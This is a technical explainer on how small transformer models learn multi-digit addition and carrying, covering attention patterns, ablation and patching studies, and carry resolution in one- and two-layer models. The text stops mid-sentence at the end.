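The harder order may still suit someone studying how a network resolves carries, because it forces the network to look ahead. Baeumel and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the second answer digit from the model's activations at "=", before it had written any of the answer. Switching to the harder order raised the probe's accuracy from 11% to 29% in models that read and wrote numbers digit by digit, and from 12% to 69% in models that read each number whole but wrote the answer digit by digit.

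Padding every operand with zeros to a fixed length, so that 45+8 becomes 45+08, keeps each column at the same positions. A head can then find its digits by position alone, and attention maps are much easier to read. However, this training does not prepare the model for longer numbers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) addresses this problem with index hints, which are extra tokens that label each digit's place.

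Putting spaces between digits can affect accuracy. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained models to multiply two four-digit numbers, padded with zeros. The best of three runs with spaces got 89% of the answers right, while the only run without spaces got 1%. The researchers suggest that the space gives each answer digit a position with no other function, but they have not yet tested this against other explanations.

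### Fresh data and edge cases

Quirke and colleagues generate new questions at every training step, so a five-digit model can't succeed by memorising whole questions. It could still memorise the answers for all 100 digit pairs, because every pair appears often in every column. Training on fresh data therefore doesn't show whether the model uses a table or a formula. Small tasks have too few questions for this approach. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481, so researchers must keep some out of the training data to test whether the model generalises.

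Because long cascades are rare, Quirke and colleagues also enriched about 60% of their training examples with edge cases. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* describes a systematic method that first draws the length of the carry chain, with every length equally likely, and then draws a random question containing a chain of that length. Models that write the highest digit first could then handle sums longer than any in training, even with the longest possible cascade. Satariyan and colleagues made a similar adjustment for multiplication, so that every possible number of carries was well represented.

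Enrichment can introduce its own shortcut. In random data, a carry reaches a column that sums to 9 about half the time. If the added examples all send a carry through their 9s, U nearly always means 1, and a model can do well by assuming it always does. The generator should therefore also produce questions such as 555+444, where no carry reaches the 9s. Enrichment also affects later measurements. If ablating a node makes the model fail on 5% of enriched questions, it may cause failures on a much smaller share of random ones.

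### The smallest model that worked

Quirke and colleagues wanted a small model because they expected it to be easier to understand, and they list changes that failed to lower the loss. Adding more cascades to the training data sped up training but did not improve accuracy. Using four or five heads instead of three in a single layer did not help, and neither did using two layers with two heads each. They also replaced "=" with the word "equals", one letter per token, to give the model more steps before its first answer digit, but this did not lower the loss either.

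If the model has one layer, that last failure follows from its architecture. Its heads read only the embeddings of earlier tokens, and the embeddings of the letters in "equals" contain no information about the digits. Anything the model computes at those extra positions stays there, because there is no later head to move it to another position.

The smallest shape that substantially reduced the loss had two layers with three heads each. The five-digit model of this shape made no errors in a million questions. Models of the same shape, retrained for each length from 6 to 13 digits, made at most three errors each.

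One layer is large enough in principle. A head could weight each column by its place value, and an MLP could check whether the total reaches 100,000. But the MLP would have to tell 99,999 from 100,000, and training did not produce a solution that precise. The minimum size also depends on the format. In the AdderBoard challenge run by Papailiopoulos, entrants may choose their own data format and training schedule. The first two entries, by the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, added ten-digit numbers with 1,644 and 6,080 parameters, compared with around ten million in the models of Quirke and colleagues.

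## Reading attention patterns in a one-layer addition model

Quirke and Barez trained a network with one layer, three attention heads and one MLP to add five-digit numbers. It was less accurate than the two-layer models that followed, but later work on column addition borrows its sub-tasks and much of its method from this study. The network trained on new questions at every step, about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible ones (an appendix puts it nearer 1.5 million), and the researchers made long carry cascades more common than they would be in random questions. The final loss was low, although training covered less than 0.02% of the possible questions. The researchers then examined which tokens each head attends to.

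### The double staircase

Quirke and Barez show the map for 54321+77779=132100, which has 18 tokens at positions 0 to 17, with "=" at position 11. From "=" onwards, each head puts its weight on one digit pair per row, moving one column to the right each time. This makes two descending staircases, one across each operand.

The heads are offset from one another by a step. One head reaches a given pair first, another reaches it at the next position, and the last reaches it one position later still. In any one row, the three heads therefore fetch three neighbouring pairs. Write Aₙ for the answer digit in column n, and number the heads in the order in which they reach a pair:

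| Position | Digit predicted | Head 3 fetches | Head 2 fetches | Head 1 fetches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | A3 | column 3 | column 2 | column 1 |
| 14 | A2 | column 2 | column 1 | column 0 |
| 15 | A1 | column 1 | column 0 | nothing needed |
| 16 | A0 | column 0 | nothing needed | nothing needed |

Models trained on ten and fifteen digits have the same staircases, with steps still three tokens wide.

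For A3, the thousands digit in the question above, head 3 fetches 4 and 7, head 2 fetches 3 and 7, and head 1 fetches 2 and 7. In Quirke and Barez's account, head 3 supplies the digit sum of the column itself, which is 1 because 4+7=11. Head 2 supplies the carry state of the column to the right, which is 1 because 3+7=10. Head 1 supplies whether the column after that carries by itself, which it does not because 2+7=9. The MLP combines the three and gets 1+1=2, which is correct.

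Head 1 makes no difference to that digit, because the hundreds column carries regardless of what comes from below. It does matter for the next digit, A2. Its digit sum is 0, the tens column is in state U, and the units column, 1+9, carries. The units carry turns the U into a carry, so A2 is 0+1=1. In this account, the model passes nothing from one answer digit to the next, so it fetches the tens pair three times, for three different purposes.

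### What the ablations show

Quirke and Barez first removed one position at a time. Losing any of positions 0 to 10, or position 17, left the average loss at 0.070. Losing any of the six positions in between raised it well above their threshold of 0.08. They then repeated the test on 100 hand-made questions and 64 random ones, and recorded which answer digits came out wrong:

| Position removed | Average loss | Most common failure | Count | Next most common |
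|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.322 | only A5 wrong | 47 | 7 |
| 12 | 0.497 | only A4 wrong | 97 | 7 |
| 13 | 0.604 | only A3 wrong | 85 | 5 |
| 14 | 0.921 | only A2 wrong | 72 | 4 |
| 15 | 1.181 | only A1 wrong | 74 | 3 |
| 16 | 1.021 | only A0 wrong | 82 | 9 |

Quirke and Barez conclude that the model starts late, finishes the sum in six steps, and works out one digit per step. The architecture alone is enough to produce their clean numbers. They describe the test as ablating all the heads at a position, but they set the whole residual stream at the end of the layer to zero. In a one-layer network, that vector affects only the prediction made at its own position. As long as the correct answer digits stay in the sequence, zeroing it cannot change any other digit, whatever method the network has learned. The stray failures must then be questions that the intact model already got wrong.

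The same applies to the finding that the model uses nothing computed before "=". A one-layer network has no later head that could retrieve a carry computed at an earlier token. Quirke and Barez nevertheless call it feasible for the model to compute some carries earlier, and suggest that training may favour a compact algorithm.

Removing one head at a time is more informative, since all three heads are available at every position. On questions without carries, replacing the output of head 1 or head 2 with its mean raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.08, while doing the same to head 3 raised it to 3.7. An appendix gives different figures, 0.016, 4.712 and 0.062 for heads labelled 0, 1 and 2, but again only one head, here labelled 1, is indispensable. These figures probably come from another training run or another set of questions, and the order of the labels is arbitrary.

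Quirke and Barez take this to confirm that head 3 computes the digit sum. I would be more cautious if the loss is the only evidence, because the result shows only that head 3 supplies the column's own digits, which any method of addition needs.

With fixed attention weights, the MLP must do the wrap from 9 back to 0. Questions without carries also cannot test the roles proposed for heads 1 and 2, because those heads have no carry to pass on.

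A second model provides better evidence. Quirke and Barez trained it with a different seed and optimiser, and required a "+" at the start of the answer. They ablated its heads one by one and found that A0 depends on one head, A1 on two, and each higher digit on all three. These counts match the number of pairs that the staircase account assigns to each digit, and the architecture doesn't require them. In this model the useful computation begins at the answer's "+" rather than at "=", because the "+" is now the position just before the first digit.

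### Does the MLP hold sixty keys?

The last step of the account, the 60-entry table in the MLP, is the least certain. Quirke and Barez support it by arguing that the MLP is large enough to store 60 entries without interference, but they acknowledge that they did not prove it by experiment. In their summary of the algorithm in *Official Repository for Understanding Integer Addition in Transformers* (2024), they leave out this caveat and write that the MLP combines the results "using 60 trigrams".

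The MLP's capacity is weak evidence that it stores a table, because an MLP with room for a table also has room for a formula. The task also doesn't require sixty separate entries. In forty of the combinations, head 2 outputs a definite 0 or 1, so the value from head 1 is irrelevant. The answer digit ultimately depends only on the digit sum and whether a carry arrives, which makes twenty cases.

Activation patching could test the proposal on two questions that differ only in their hundreds digits, which sum to 3 in one and 8 in the other, so both columns have carry state 0. If head 2 passes on only the state, swapping its output at position 13 between the two questions should leave every MLP neuron's activation unchanged. If any change, the MLP is receiving more than the three-valued key.

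A second test would distinguish the table from the weighted sum described earlier, s₃ + s₂/10 + s₁/100. It would set both tens digits to 9, so that s₁ is 18, and multiply by 1.5 the part of head 1's output that varies with the digits. Under the weighted sum, when s₂ = 8, the two lower terms rise from 0.98 to 1.07, passing 1 and producing a false carry. When s₂ = 3, they rise only from 0.48 to 0.57, and the answer stays the same. A table keyed by carry state has the same entry for both questions, so the change should affect both in the same way.

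The MLP may not work as a neat lookup table. Kruthoff also found the staircase attention pattern in one-layer models of three-digit addition, but their MLPs were hard to reverse engineer, and their internal values never grouped questions by whether they required carrying a 1.

### A failure predicted from the map

If each answer digit depends on only three pairs, the model should get a digit wrong when the carry into it starts outside those pairs. In 445+555=1000, the thousands digit depends on the pairs 0+0, 4+5 and 4+5, but the carry starts in the units pair, 5+5. The model should therefore write 0 for the thousands digit and get the other digits right, giving 0000 instead of 1000.

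Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis, then confirmed it by experiment. The extra cascades in the training data had not fixed it.

Quirke and colleagues later counted 12,621 errors per million (a 95% interval of 1.24% to 1.28%). This fits a window of three pairs far better than a window of two, since a rule that used only the column itself and the one to its right would fail on about 17% of questions. The error rate is also slightly below the 1.35% expected from a strict three-pair rule, so the network gets at least 6% of the long cascades right. Oddly, the same paper illustrates the one-layer failure with 555+446 predicted as 0901, which is the answer from a two-pair rule. A three-pair rule would give 0001.

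The losses by digit fit the three-pair rule less well. At the end of training, Quirke and Barez report a loss below 0.001 for A5 and A4, 0.003 for A3, 0.008 for A2 and 0.046 for A1. The rule can fail only on A3, A4 and A5, yet the highest loss is on A1, which needs just two pairs. Training batches held only 64 questions, so each final loss may reflect very few long cascades, but that doesn't explain the high loss on A1.

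They also noticed that the highest column trained faster than the middle ones, and suggested that the model benefits from using all its heads at "=", but did not work out how. Work done at "=" can reach the next position only through the 0 or 1 that the model writes there. This digit helps in one case, when the top column sums to 9. A leading 1 then means that A4 is 0, and a leading 0 means that it is 9.

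### Two heads, four heads

The match between heads and sub-tasks depends on the number of heads, and Quirke and Barez chose three because it gave the clearest separation. Two heads also work, but then a single head attends to several pairs in the same row. It can still keep the columns distinct. If it puts an attention weight of 0.45 on each digit of one pair and 0.05 on each digit of the next, its output varies mostly with the first pair and slightly with the second, and the MLP can use information about both.

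With four heads, two of the staircases coincide exactly, and ablating either of those heads raises the loss. The two heads seem to split one sub-task, each supplying part of a value. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may also put no weight on a token because another head already does the same work. We therefore can't count the sub-tasks by counting heads.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained their own one-layer models and found the same left-to-right pattern, with three neighbouring pairs per answer digit. For multiplication by a single digit, they also saw packing with fewer than three heads and duplication with more. They tested addition on 10,000 random questions:

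| Heads | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% |
| 2 | 98.7% |
| 3 | 99.9% |
| 4 to 6 | 100% |

A two-pair rule would score about 83% on five-digit questions, so even the single head must be providing some information about a third column. The three-head result is harder to reconcile with the attention map, because a strict three-pair rule would get about 135 of the 10,000 questions wrong and this model missed about ten. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless say that three adjacent digits per head are too few for cascading carries, and they attribute the noisy loss on those questions to this limit.

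The most likely explanation is that the model also uses attention weights too small to see. Softmax gives every permitted token some weight, and a weight of 1% looks the same as zero on a coloured grid. A small weight on a fourth column could still switch the MLP from "no carry" to "carry" when the columns above it sum to 9. Training must matter too, because Quirke and colleagues got no improvement from adding a fourth or fifth head to their one-layer models. Setting the small weights to zero in one of the more accurate models would show whether this explanation is right. If those weights carry the missing information, accuracy should fall to about 98.65%, the score of the strict three-pair rule.

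## Separating adding from carrying by ablation in two-layer models

In a one-layer model, a single MLP has to both add the digits and handle the carry, so the two steps are hard to tell apart. In a two-layer model, different parts can handle each step. Kruthoff trained two-layer models on three-digit addition and removed their parts one at a time to see whether adding and carrying fail separately.

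### Models that read the whole question at once

Most of these models are encoders, whereas the models of Quirke and Barez are decoders. Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024) explain in *ENTP* that the two differ only in the attention mask, which determines the positions a head can attend to. Only an encoder's heads can attend to later positions. With one layer, this makes no difference to the prediction at the last position, because no later layer uses what the other positions have computed. With two layers, it does. In 45+38, an encoder can store information about the units pair at both the 5 and the 8, but a decoder can store it only at the 8, because the 5 comes before the 8.

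Kruthoff's encoders also produce the whole answer in one pass. The question ends in three "=" tokens, as in 152+273===, and the model predicts one answer digit at each. The order of the digits no longer matters, but the model can't use one answer digit to work out another. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues also chose encoders in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023). They argue that a decoder learns correlations between successive tokens, which are useful in language but tiny among the digits of a number.

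Each layer has two heads and an MLP with 128 neurons. There are 500,500 questions with an answer below 1000, and Kruthoff trained on 30% of them. Six models with different random starts all reached perfect accuracy. Kruthoff then sorted the questions into five classes by where the carries fall:

| Class | Example | Share of questions | Digits that receive a carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 123+245 | 33% | none |
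| Tens carry | 152+273 | 22% | hundreds |
| Units carry | 127+245 | 22% | tens |
| Both carry | 157+268 | 18% | hundreds and tens |
| Cascade | 157+248 | 4% | hundreds and tens |

### Four steps in two layers

In Kruthoff's account, the first layer adds the digits of each column, and its output separates sums below 10 from the rest. The second layer's attention then determines which answer digits receive a carry, and the final MLP adds the 1.

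The first layer's attention maps contain the familiar staircases, in which each digit's position attends to the matching digit of the other operand. The head only copies that digit. The skip connection, the "h +" in h′ = h + Attention(h), keeps the position's own digit in the stream, so the copy is added to it. When Kruthoff removed the skip connection's information, average accuracy fell to 0.13, little better than the 0.1 expected from random guessing. The model needs the skip connection, but that connection also carries everything else in the stream, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of addition alone.

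In the second layer, one head brings in information from the column to the right. For 152+273, the position that predicts the hundreds digit attends to the 5 and the 7, where the first layer has stored information about the tens sum. The other head and the skip connection supply information about the hundreds column itself.

### Removing one part at a time

In each model, one of the two second-layer heads, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, mattered more than the other. The table gives the accuracy of the hundreds and tens digits, averaged over the six models, after zero ablation of this head or the final MLP. A dagger marks the digits that should receive a carry.

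| Class | No decision head: hundreds | No decision head: tens | No final MLP: hundreds | No final MLP: tens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Tens carry | 1.00† | 0.49 | 0.14† | 0.99 |
| Units carry | 0.58 | 1.00† | 0.89 | 0.10† |
| Both carry | 1.00† | 1.00† | 0.14† | 0.01† |
| Cascade | 1.00† | 1.00† | 0.12† | 0.00† |

The units digit, which never receives a carry, stays at 0.96 or above throughout.

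Kruthoff also calculated a "corrected" accuracy, the share of digits that become right after adding a missing 1 or subtracting an extra 1. In every cell, the two accuracies add up to 1.00, so every wrong digit is off by one. Without the final MLP, at most 14% of the digits that should receive a carry are right, and adding 1 corrects all the others.

Corrected accuracy is much better evidence than a rise in loss, which many kinds of damage could cause, because it tests a prediction about which wrong digit the model will write. If removing the final MLP had scrambled the digits, the errors would have been spread over the nine wrong digits, and adding 1 would have corrected about one in nine of them.

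In the same columns, the network already wraps sums from 9 back to 0 before the final MLP. In 152+273, for example, the tens digits sum to 12 and the answer digit is 2. Without the final MLP, the model still gets this digit right in 99% of such questions. Attention with fixed weights cannot produce the wrap, as shown earlier, so some nonlinear step before the final MLP must have done it. The first layer's MLP is the obvious candidate.

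### What the decision head contributes

The results for the decision head are harder to interpret. Without it, digits that should receive a carry are always right, and the others are either right or one too high. Kruthoff concludes that the model needs this head to determine where a carry belongs, and describes the ablated model as unsure about the digits that receive none. But accuracy on those digits varies widely between the six models, with a standard deviation of about 0.38, so the average of 0.52 may combine models that nearly always add an unneeded 1 with models that rarely do.

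The decision head also can't be the only source of information about carries. If the network without it had no information about the units column when predicting the tens digit, it would have to predict the same tens digit for 127+245 and 123+245, which differ only in the units. Without the head, accuracy is still 1.00 whenever the tens digit should receive a carry, and those questions include every pair of tens digits. The network would then add a 1 to every tens digit and get all the no-carry questions wrong, but it gets 31% of them right. This agrees with Kruthoff's remark that in other runs the route through this head is typically not the only one.

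Zero ablation may also explain why the errors go in only one direction. The head normally sends one kind of vector when a carry is due and another when it isn't. The zero vector is neither, and the final MLP may happen to treat it as a carry. Patching the head's output from a no-carry question into a question with a carry would be more informative. If the account is right, the digit should then come out one too low.

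Huang (2026) points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that accuracy close to 100% can hide a loss of confidence that doesn't change the top prediction. An accuracy of 1.00 in the table therefore shows that the model still predicted the digit correctly after the ablation, but not that the head had no effect on the prediction.

### The neurons that add the 1

Kruthoff next looked for the neurons in the final MLP that do the carrying, by selecting those more active on classes with a carry than on the no-carry class. In one model, this gave about 86 neurons, and removing them stopped all carrying. Accuracy was 0 on digits that should receive a carry and 1 on all others, and adding the missing carry of 1 corrected every error. This result is cleaner than the one from removing the whole MLP, but 86 neurons are two thirds of the layer, so the carrying is hardly confined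 to a small group.

The neuron test is most useful in wider models. In most models with 1,024 MLP neurons, removing the whole layer damaged answers throughout, so that test could not separate carrying from other work. Kruthoff still identified about 650 neurons relevant to carrying. In a model with 512 neurons, all digits without a carry stayed correct after about 282 neurons were removed. When only the tens carry, accuracy on the hundreds digit fell to 0.05, and adding 1 to that digit raised it to 0.94. When both columns carry, the same correction repaired only 67% of the tens digits, and 10% were wrong in some other way.

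Another of Kruthoff's tests is less informative about carrying. The final MLP moves the vectors of questions with the same answer digit closer together, reducing the spread of their similarities to 0.42 of its previous size for the hundreds, 0.13 for the tens and 0.28 for the units. But the units digit never receives a carry, so carrying cannot be the only cause of this effect.

### What the internal values look like

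PCA on 20,000 questions is consistent with the ablations. After the first layer's attention, the main direction separates column sums below 10 from the rest. After that layer's MLP, the groups are tighter, and a second direction separates sums of exactly 9. The resulting three groups are the carry states described earlier, although the training data does not label them.

At the answer positions, the second layer's attention groups the questions by whether the digit receives a carry. For the hundreds digit, it separates the no-carry and units-carry classes from the other three. This separation depends on the decision head, since ablating that head mixes the classes and ablating the other head does not. After the final MLP, the vectors are grouped by the answer digit instead.

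In one model, the vectors for the tens digit formed a pentagon just before the final MLP, with answer digits that differ by 5 sharing a corner (0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on). The vectors for questions with a carry formed the same pentagon rotated by one corner, and a third direction encoded whether a carry was due. We would expect this if the pentagon encodes the digit sum before the carry and the model stores the carry separately until the MLP combines them.

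### Does the division survive a change of model?

Kruthoff found much the same split between adding and carrying in a decoder, where the first layer stores each column's sum at the second operand's digit. In an encoder for four-digit addition, every digit that should have received a carry was wrong after the final MLP was removed, and adding 1 to each of these digits corrected them all.

The location of each step varies more between models. One two-layer model trained on a smaller share of the questions already moved information between columns in its first layer. In three-layer models, no single head acted as the decision head. Removing the final MLP still stopped most carries, but in the cascade class the tens digit stayed 99% correct, so an earlier part must have added the carried 1 to that digit.

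*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar sequence in a four-layer model of two-digit addition with one head per layer. The first layer attends to the digits of the column, and the second attends to the carry only when there is one. This model was trained to use few attention connections. An ordinary model also got the sums right, but its attention was spread widely.

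### The sudden appearance of the staircase

Kruthoff's one-layer encoders never reached perfect accuracy, but they show when the attention pattern forms. After a period of slow progress, a head's attention at some positions suddenly switches to a staircase pattern, and the loss drops. The two heads can switch at different times. Kruthoff distinguishes this from grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises, because here training and test performance improve together. In larger models the switch happens very early in training.

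Later experiments suggest that attention holds such models back. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained one-layer models to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. They then retrained the models with some parts fixed at their final values from the start. With the attention and embedding weights fixed, the plateau disappeared, but fixing the MLP or the embeddings alone did not help. They also found that attention moved gradually towards the right tokens before the loss fell, both in this task and in adding numbers of up to four digits. Kruthoff, by contrast, reports checking that the attention pattern itself changes suddenly. Gopalani and Hu's main experiments used attention without a softmax, which may account for some of the difference.

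### Longer sums and priming

Kruthoff's models learned to add and carry in separate steps, but they do not repeat those steps on longer numbers. After training on three-digit sums padded to six digits with zeros, they got only 10% to 15% of six-digit sums right. One model's accuracy fell from about 20% at epoch 500, halfway through training, to 2% at the end, as its staircases decayed in the upper columns.

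The training data helps explain this. Every training answer was below 1000, so the upper three digits were always 0 and the model could stop adding there without hurting its accuracy on the training data. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, found a related problem in small decoders trained on every two-digit sum. In those sums, the hundreds digit was always 0 or 1, depending on the carry. Even after the models were trained on the three-digit layout, the hundreds digit they produced tended to follow the carry rather than the true value.

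Jelassi and colleagues had introduced priming, a remedy that adds a few long examples to the training set. They needed it for multiplication but not for addition. Without priming, their best encoder, trained on numbers of up to five digits, got 98.3% of 15-digit sums right, provided that it encoded the distance between tokens and not their absolute positions. Kruthoff's models also used a relative encoding, so relative encoding alone is not enough to generalize to longer numbers.

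Kruthoff included 100 six-digit sums in the training data alongside about 150,000 three-digit ones. This priming raised accuracy on six-digit sums to 93%. The primed model's attention maps had clear staircases across all six columns, and its second layer still separated questions by whether a carry was due. But removing the final MLP had a different effect than before, leaving carries into the upper three digits largely intact and damaging most other digits. Kruthoff suspects that priming extends parts the model had already developed for three digits. The attention maps support this, but the MLP result suggests that priming also changed how the model adds the carry.

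Fine-tuning gave similar accuracy. Kruthoff took the unprimed model at epoch 500 and trained it for another 50 epochs on 500 six-digit sums. It then got 94% of six-digit and 97% of three-digit sums right. The overall size of the weights changed by only 0.2%, which Kruthoff takes as a sign that the model stayed close to the original. But weights can change a lot without changing their overall size, so the distance between the old and new weights would be a better measure. Priming worked less well in decoders, where 500 long examples raised six-digit accuracy to only 59% and lowered three-digit accuracy.

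A model could score 93% and still fail on every sum in which a carry passes through two or more columns, the hardest kind. These make up roughly 2% of random six-digit sums, so the 100 priming examples would contain about two of them.

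## How carries are resolved across many digits

The one-layer model of Quirke and Barez usually failed when a carry had to pass through two or more columns. The two-layer decoders that Quirke and colleagues trained add numbers of up to 13 digits almost without error. The July 2026 version of *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* gives the fullest account of how they do it. An earlier version described seven addition models as fully understood. The 2026 version covers 46 models and adds causal tests, but its claims are more cautious because some of the new results don't fit the original description of when the model computes its carries.

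### A map of one five-digit model

The main worked example is a five-digit model with three heads in each layer. Its sequence has 18 tokens, numbered from 0, with "=" at position 11 and no sign before the answer. Quirke and colleagues used ablation, PCA and patching to assign each intermediate value to particular nodes. The table applies their map to 55555+44446=100001, in which 5+6 starts a carry and the other four columns each sum to 9. As before, STₙ is the carry state of column n, SVₙ its resolved carry and SAₙ its digit sum. The heads in the table are numbered 0 to 2 and are all in the first layer.

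| Position | Token there | Values and nodes | Values in this sum | Digit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | hundreds of second operand | ST₂ (head 1, MLP) | U | |
| 9 | tens of second operand | ST₁ (head 1, MLP) | U | |
| 10 | units of second operand | SV₁ (head 1, MLP) | 1 | |
| 11 | "=" | SV₃ (head 1), ST₄ (head 2), SV₄ (MLP) | 1, U, 1 | A5 = 1 |
| 12 | A5 | SA₄ (heads 0 and 2), SV₃ (head 1) | 9, 1 | A4 = 0 |
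| 13 | A4 | SA₃ (heads 0 and 2), SV₂ (head 1) | 9, 1 | A3 = 0 |
| 14 | A3 | SA₂ (heads 0 and 2), SV₁ (head 1) | 9, 1 | A2 = 0 |
| 15 | A2 | SA₁ (heads 0 and 2), units carry (head 1) | 9, 1 | A1 = 0 |
| 16 | A1 | SA₀ (heads 0 and 2) | 1 | A0 = 1 |

At position 10, the tens are in state U and the units in state 1, so TriAdd gives a resolved carry of 1 out of the tens. At "=", the model merges this carry with the states of the hundreds and thousands, and then with the state of the highest column. All three columns are in state U, so the carry stays 1 and becomes the first answer digit. At each of the next four positions, the MLPs add a carry of 1 to a digit sum of 9 and get 0. The units digit receives no carry, so it is just the digit sum, 1.

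Removing head 1 at position 10 damages A5, A4, A3 and A2 but not A1 or A0. This ablation supports the map particularly well because a carry out of the tens column can reach exactly those four digits.

The three PCA clusters described earlier support several other entries, although the plot for position 10 could show either two groups or three. Quirke and colleagues had no comparable way to inspect the MLPs, so where ablation showed that the model needs both a head and an MLP, they attributed the value to both. They also wrote the algorithm as a Python program, which completed a million additions without an error. This shows that the algorithm is correct, but not that the network uses it.

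The model doesn't always use a value it has already computed. To predict A2, it needs the resolved carry out of the tens, which the map places at position 10. But patching showed that the heads at position 14 attend to the tens digits again, and that the model uses the value from position 10 only when it differs from the result at position 14. The tens digits alone determine the carry in 90 of the 100 possible pairs. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the model learned to rely on these digits early in training, when doing so was enough for 90% accuracy, and later learned to use the stored value for the remaining cases. In 55555+44446, the tens are in state U, so the carry depends on the stored value.

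### What the map leaves out

The map contains no second-layer heads, so it can't be complete. A first-layer head at "=" reads only the embeddings of earlier tokens, not the states that the first-layer MLPs write at positions 8, 9 and 10, because those MLPs run after the first layer's attention. Only a second-layer head can bring these results to "=". Head 1 at position 11 therefore can't be applying TriAdd to them, although the map implies that it does.

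Ablation shows that the model needs the nodes at positions 8 to 10 to predict A5. It would not need them if that head instead fetched raw digits from several columns and the MLP computed the carry.

Another five-digit model, whose answers begin with a sign, fits this reasoning. Quirke and colleagues found useful second-layer heads at the positions that predict A5, A4, A3 and A2, but none at those that predict A1 and A0. The only carry that can affect A1 comes from the units pair, which a first-layer head can fetch directly. The higher digits may depend on several columns, and for these the model uses second-layer heads, which can read stored results.

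### What the 46 models have in common

Quirke and colleagues tested each model on a million questions per operation and counted the errors. In 29 of the 46 models, there were fewer than 10 errors per million:

| Type of model | Models | Fewer than 10 errors per million |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 16 | 13 |
| Subtraction only | 7 | 2 |
| Addition and subtraction (mixed) | 23 | 14 |

The count of 29 applies the limit to each operation separately. Two of the mixed models made more than 10 errors across both operations combined. The three addition-only models that failed to meet the limit were the one-layer model, a 14-digit model with 199 errors and a 15-digit model with exactly 10.

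Long cascades are rare, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that a model handles them correctly. If the test questions were uniformly random, we should expect only about 3 in 10 million 13-digit sums to have a carry that passes through seven or more columns.

All 27 accurate addition and mixed models perform the same sub-tasks in the same order. They compute carry states, combine them into resolved carries, and add those to the digit sums at the answer positions. To find the sub-tasks, Quirke and colleagues described each one by the digits a node should attend to, the answer digit that should depend on that node, and the expected effect of ablating it. A program then searched every model for matching nodes. This method can show that the expected sub-tasks are present, but it can't find a sub-task that nobody has described.

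The models differ in which heads do each job, how much work they duplicate, and when they do it. In one six-digit model, whose answers begin with "+", the first layer computes the carry states in this order:

| Token | Carry states computed there |
|---|---|
| Tens digit of second operand | hundreds, tens |
| Units digit of second operand | thousands |
| "=" | tens (again), units |
| "+" before the answer | ten-thousands, hundred-thousands |

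The second node for the tens is redundant, and so are several nodes that record only whether a pair carries by itself. Two heads together compute each digit sum. The model also uses the answer's "+" as an extra position where it finishes computing the states.

The amount of duplication depends partly on training. Two six-digit models trained for 20,000 steps from different seeds had 28 and 35 useful heads, counting a head once for each position where it matters. Of two five-digit models trained from the same seed, the one trained for 15,000 steps had 30 useful heads and the one trained for 40,000 had 22. Neither five-digit model made an error in a million questions, so the task doesn't require all 30.

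### Swapping one carry

Quirke and colleagues ran causal tests on four models to check whether they use the sub-tasks as described, because finding the same sub-tasks in every model doesn't prove this. They replaced only the carry that decides an answer digit. That digit changed as predicted, and the other digits stayed the same. Matched control swaps left the answer unchanged.

Three questions illustrate the logic:

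- 00255+00346=000601
- 00255+00341=000596
- 00255+00348=000603

In all three questions, the hundreds digits sum to 5 and the tens digits to 9, so the hundreds digit of the answer depends on whether the units digits produce a carry. If we replace the value for the carry into the hundreds in the first question with the one from the second, the model should predict 5 instead of 6 for the hundreds digit. As a control, we patch in the value from the third question instead. Its units digits differ from those in the first question but also produce a carry, so the prediction should stay at 6. If the control changed the prediction too, the patched value would have to contain something besides the carry.

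Path patching showed that individual connections deliver the deciding carry to the combiner, the last-layer part that joins the carry to the digit sum at the answer position. It also showed that more than one route supplies the same carry. Quirke and colleagues have medium confidence in this result and medium to high confidence in the carry swaps.

They then varied the combiner's carry input gradually from its "no carry" value to its "carry" value. The output stayed near one result and then switched to the other, like a step function. They found this behaviour in addition models of five sizes and in a mixed model. The evidence is strongest when the output is measured continuously, such as by the difference between two digits' scores, because the top prediction must switch at a single point even if the scores change smoothly.

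With a step function, the combiner gives a clean result even if the incoming carry signal is somewhat too weak or too strong. But if two heads deliver the same carry and either signal alone crosses the threshold, ablating only one head leaves the result unchanged. We would have to ablate both together, or patch both with the opposite carry, to see their effect.

### Early or late?

Quirke and colleagues give two different accounts of when the model resolves carries. They describe an algorithm that completes the carries by the time the model reads "=". In their experiments, however, they used linear probes to locate the resolved carry and found it in the second layer at the answer positions. They report a lag of two to three tokens and call the process lazy propagation. Satariyan and colleagues found something similar in a multiplication model, where patching showed that the position predicting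 a digit holds the carry into that digit.

The two accounts can be partly reconciled. To predict the first answer digit, the model needs to resolve only the carry out of the highest column. An early version of the paper pointed out that applying TriAdd to the columns from right to left also produces every lower carry. But TriAdd is associative, so the model can group the columns differently and find the highest carry without computing the others. It can then resolve each lower carry when it predicts the digit that depends on it.

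This explanation still conflicts with the map, which places the resolved carry out of the tens at position 10 and the one out of the thousands at "=". I give more weight to late resolution because it fits the second-layer heads that are missing from the map. The probe results aren't conclusive, since the network may hold a carry earlier in a form that a linear probe can't read. Quirke and colleagues rate their confidence in this evidence as medium.

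### Finding the column that decides

All the accurate addition-only models have two layers, whether they add five digits or thirteen. They can't be using one layer per column, so they must have a more direct way to find the nearest column that is not in state U. Attention could do this in at least two ways.

A second-layer head could select the deciding column by giving a very low score to any column in state U and, among the rest, higher scores to higher columns. For an answer digit in the middle of the number, it would also have to ignore the columns at or above that digit. The softmax would then put nearly all the weight on the deciding column, and the head would copy that column's state. This takes one step, however many 9s lie in between.

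Alternatively, the head could keep fixed weights and leave the decision to a threshold. Let xₙ be +1 if column n is in state 1, −1 if it is in state 0, and 0 if it is in state U. For five columns, the head could compute

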